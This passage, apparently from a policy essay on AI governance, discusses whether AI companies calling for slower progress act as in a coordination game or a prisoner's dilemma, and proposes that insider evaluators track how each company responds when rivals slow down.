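| AI companies call for slower progress | Fear of a shared disaster; protection from competitors | Whether a company slows down once it can confirm that its rivals have |

Researchers may have to wait decades for some of this evidence, because officials' private views of an AI agreement are probably as secret as the 1955 memo on disarmament was.

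Evidence from inside the companies could provide an answer much sooner. Evaluators with employee-like access to several companies could record how fast each one was developing new models and when it learned that a rival had slowed down. A company that repeatedly slowed down after its rivals did would be behaving as in a coordination game, while one that sped up would be behaving as in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The evaluators would need to rule out technical problems and chip shortages, which can also slow a company down. They would also need permission to publish what they found.
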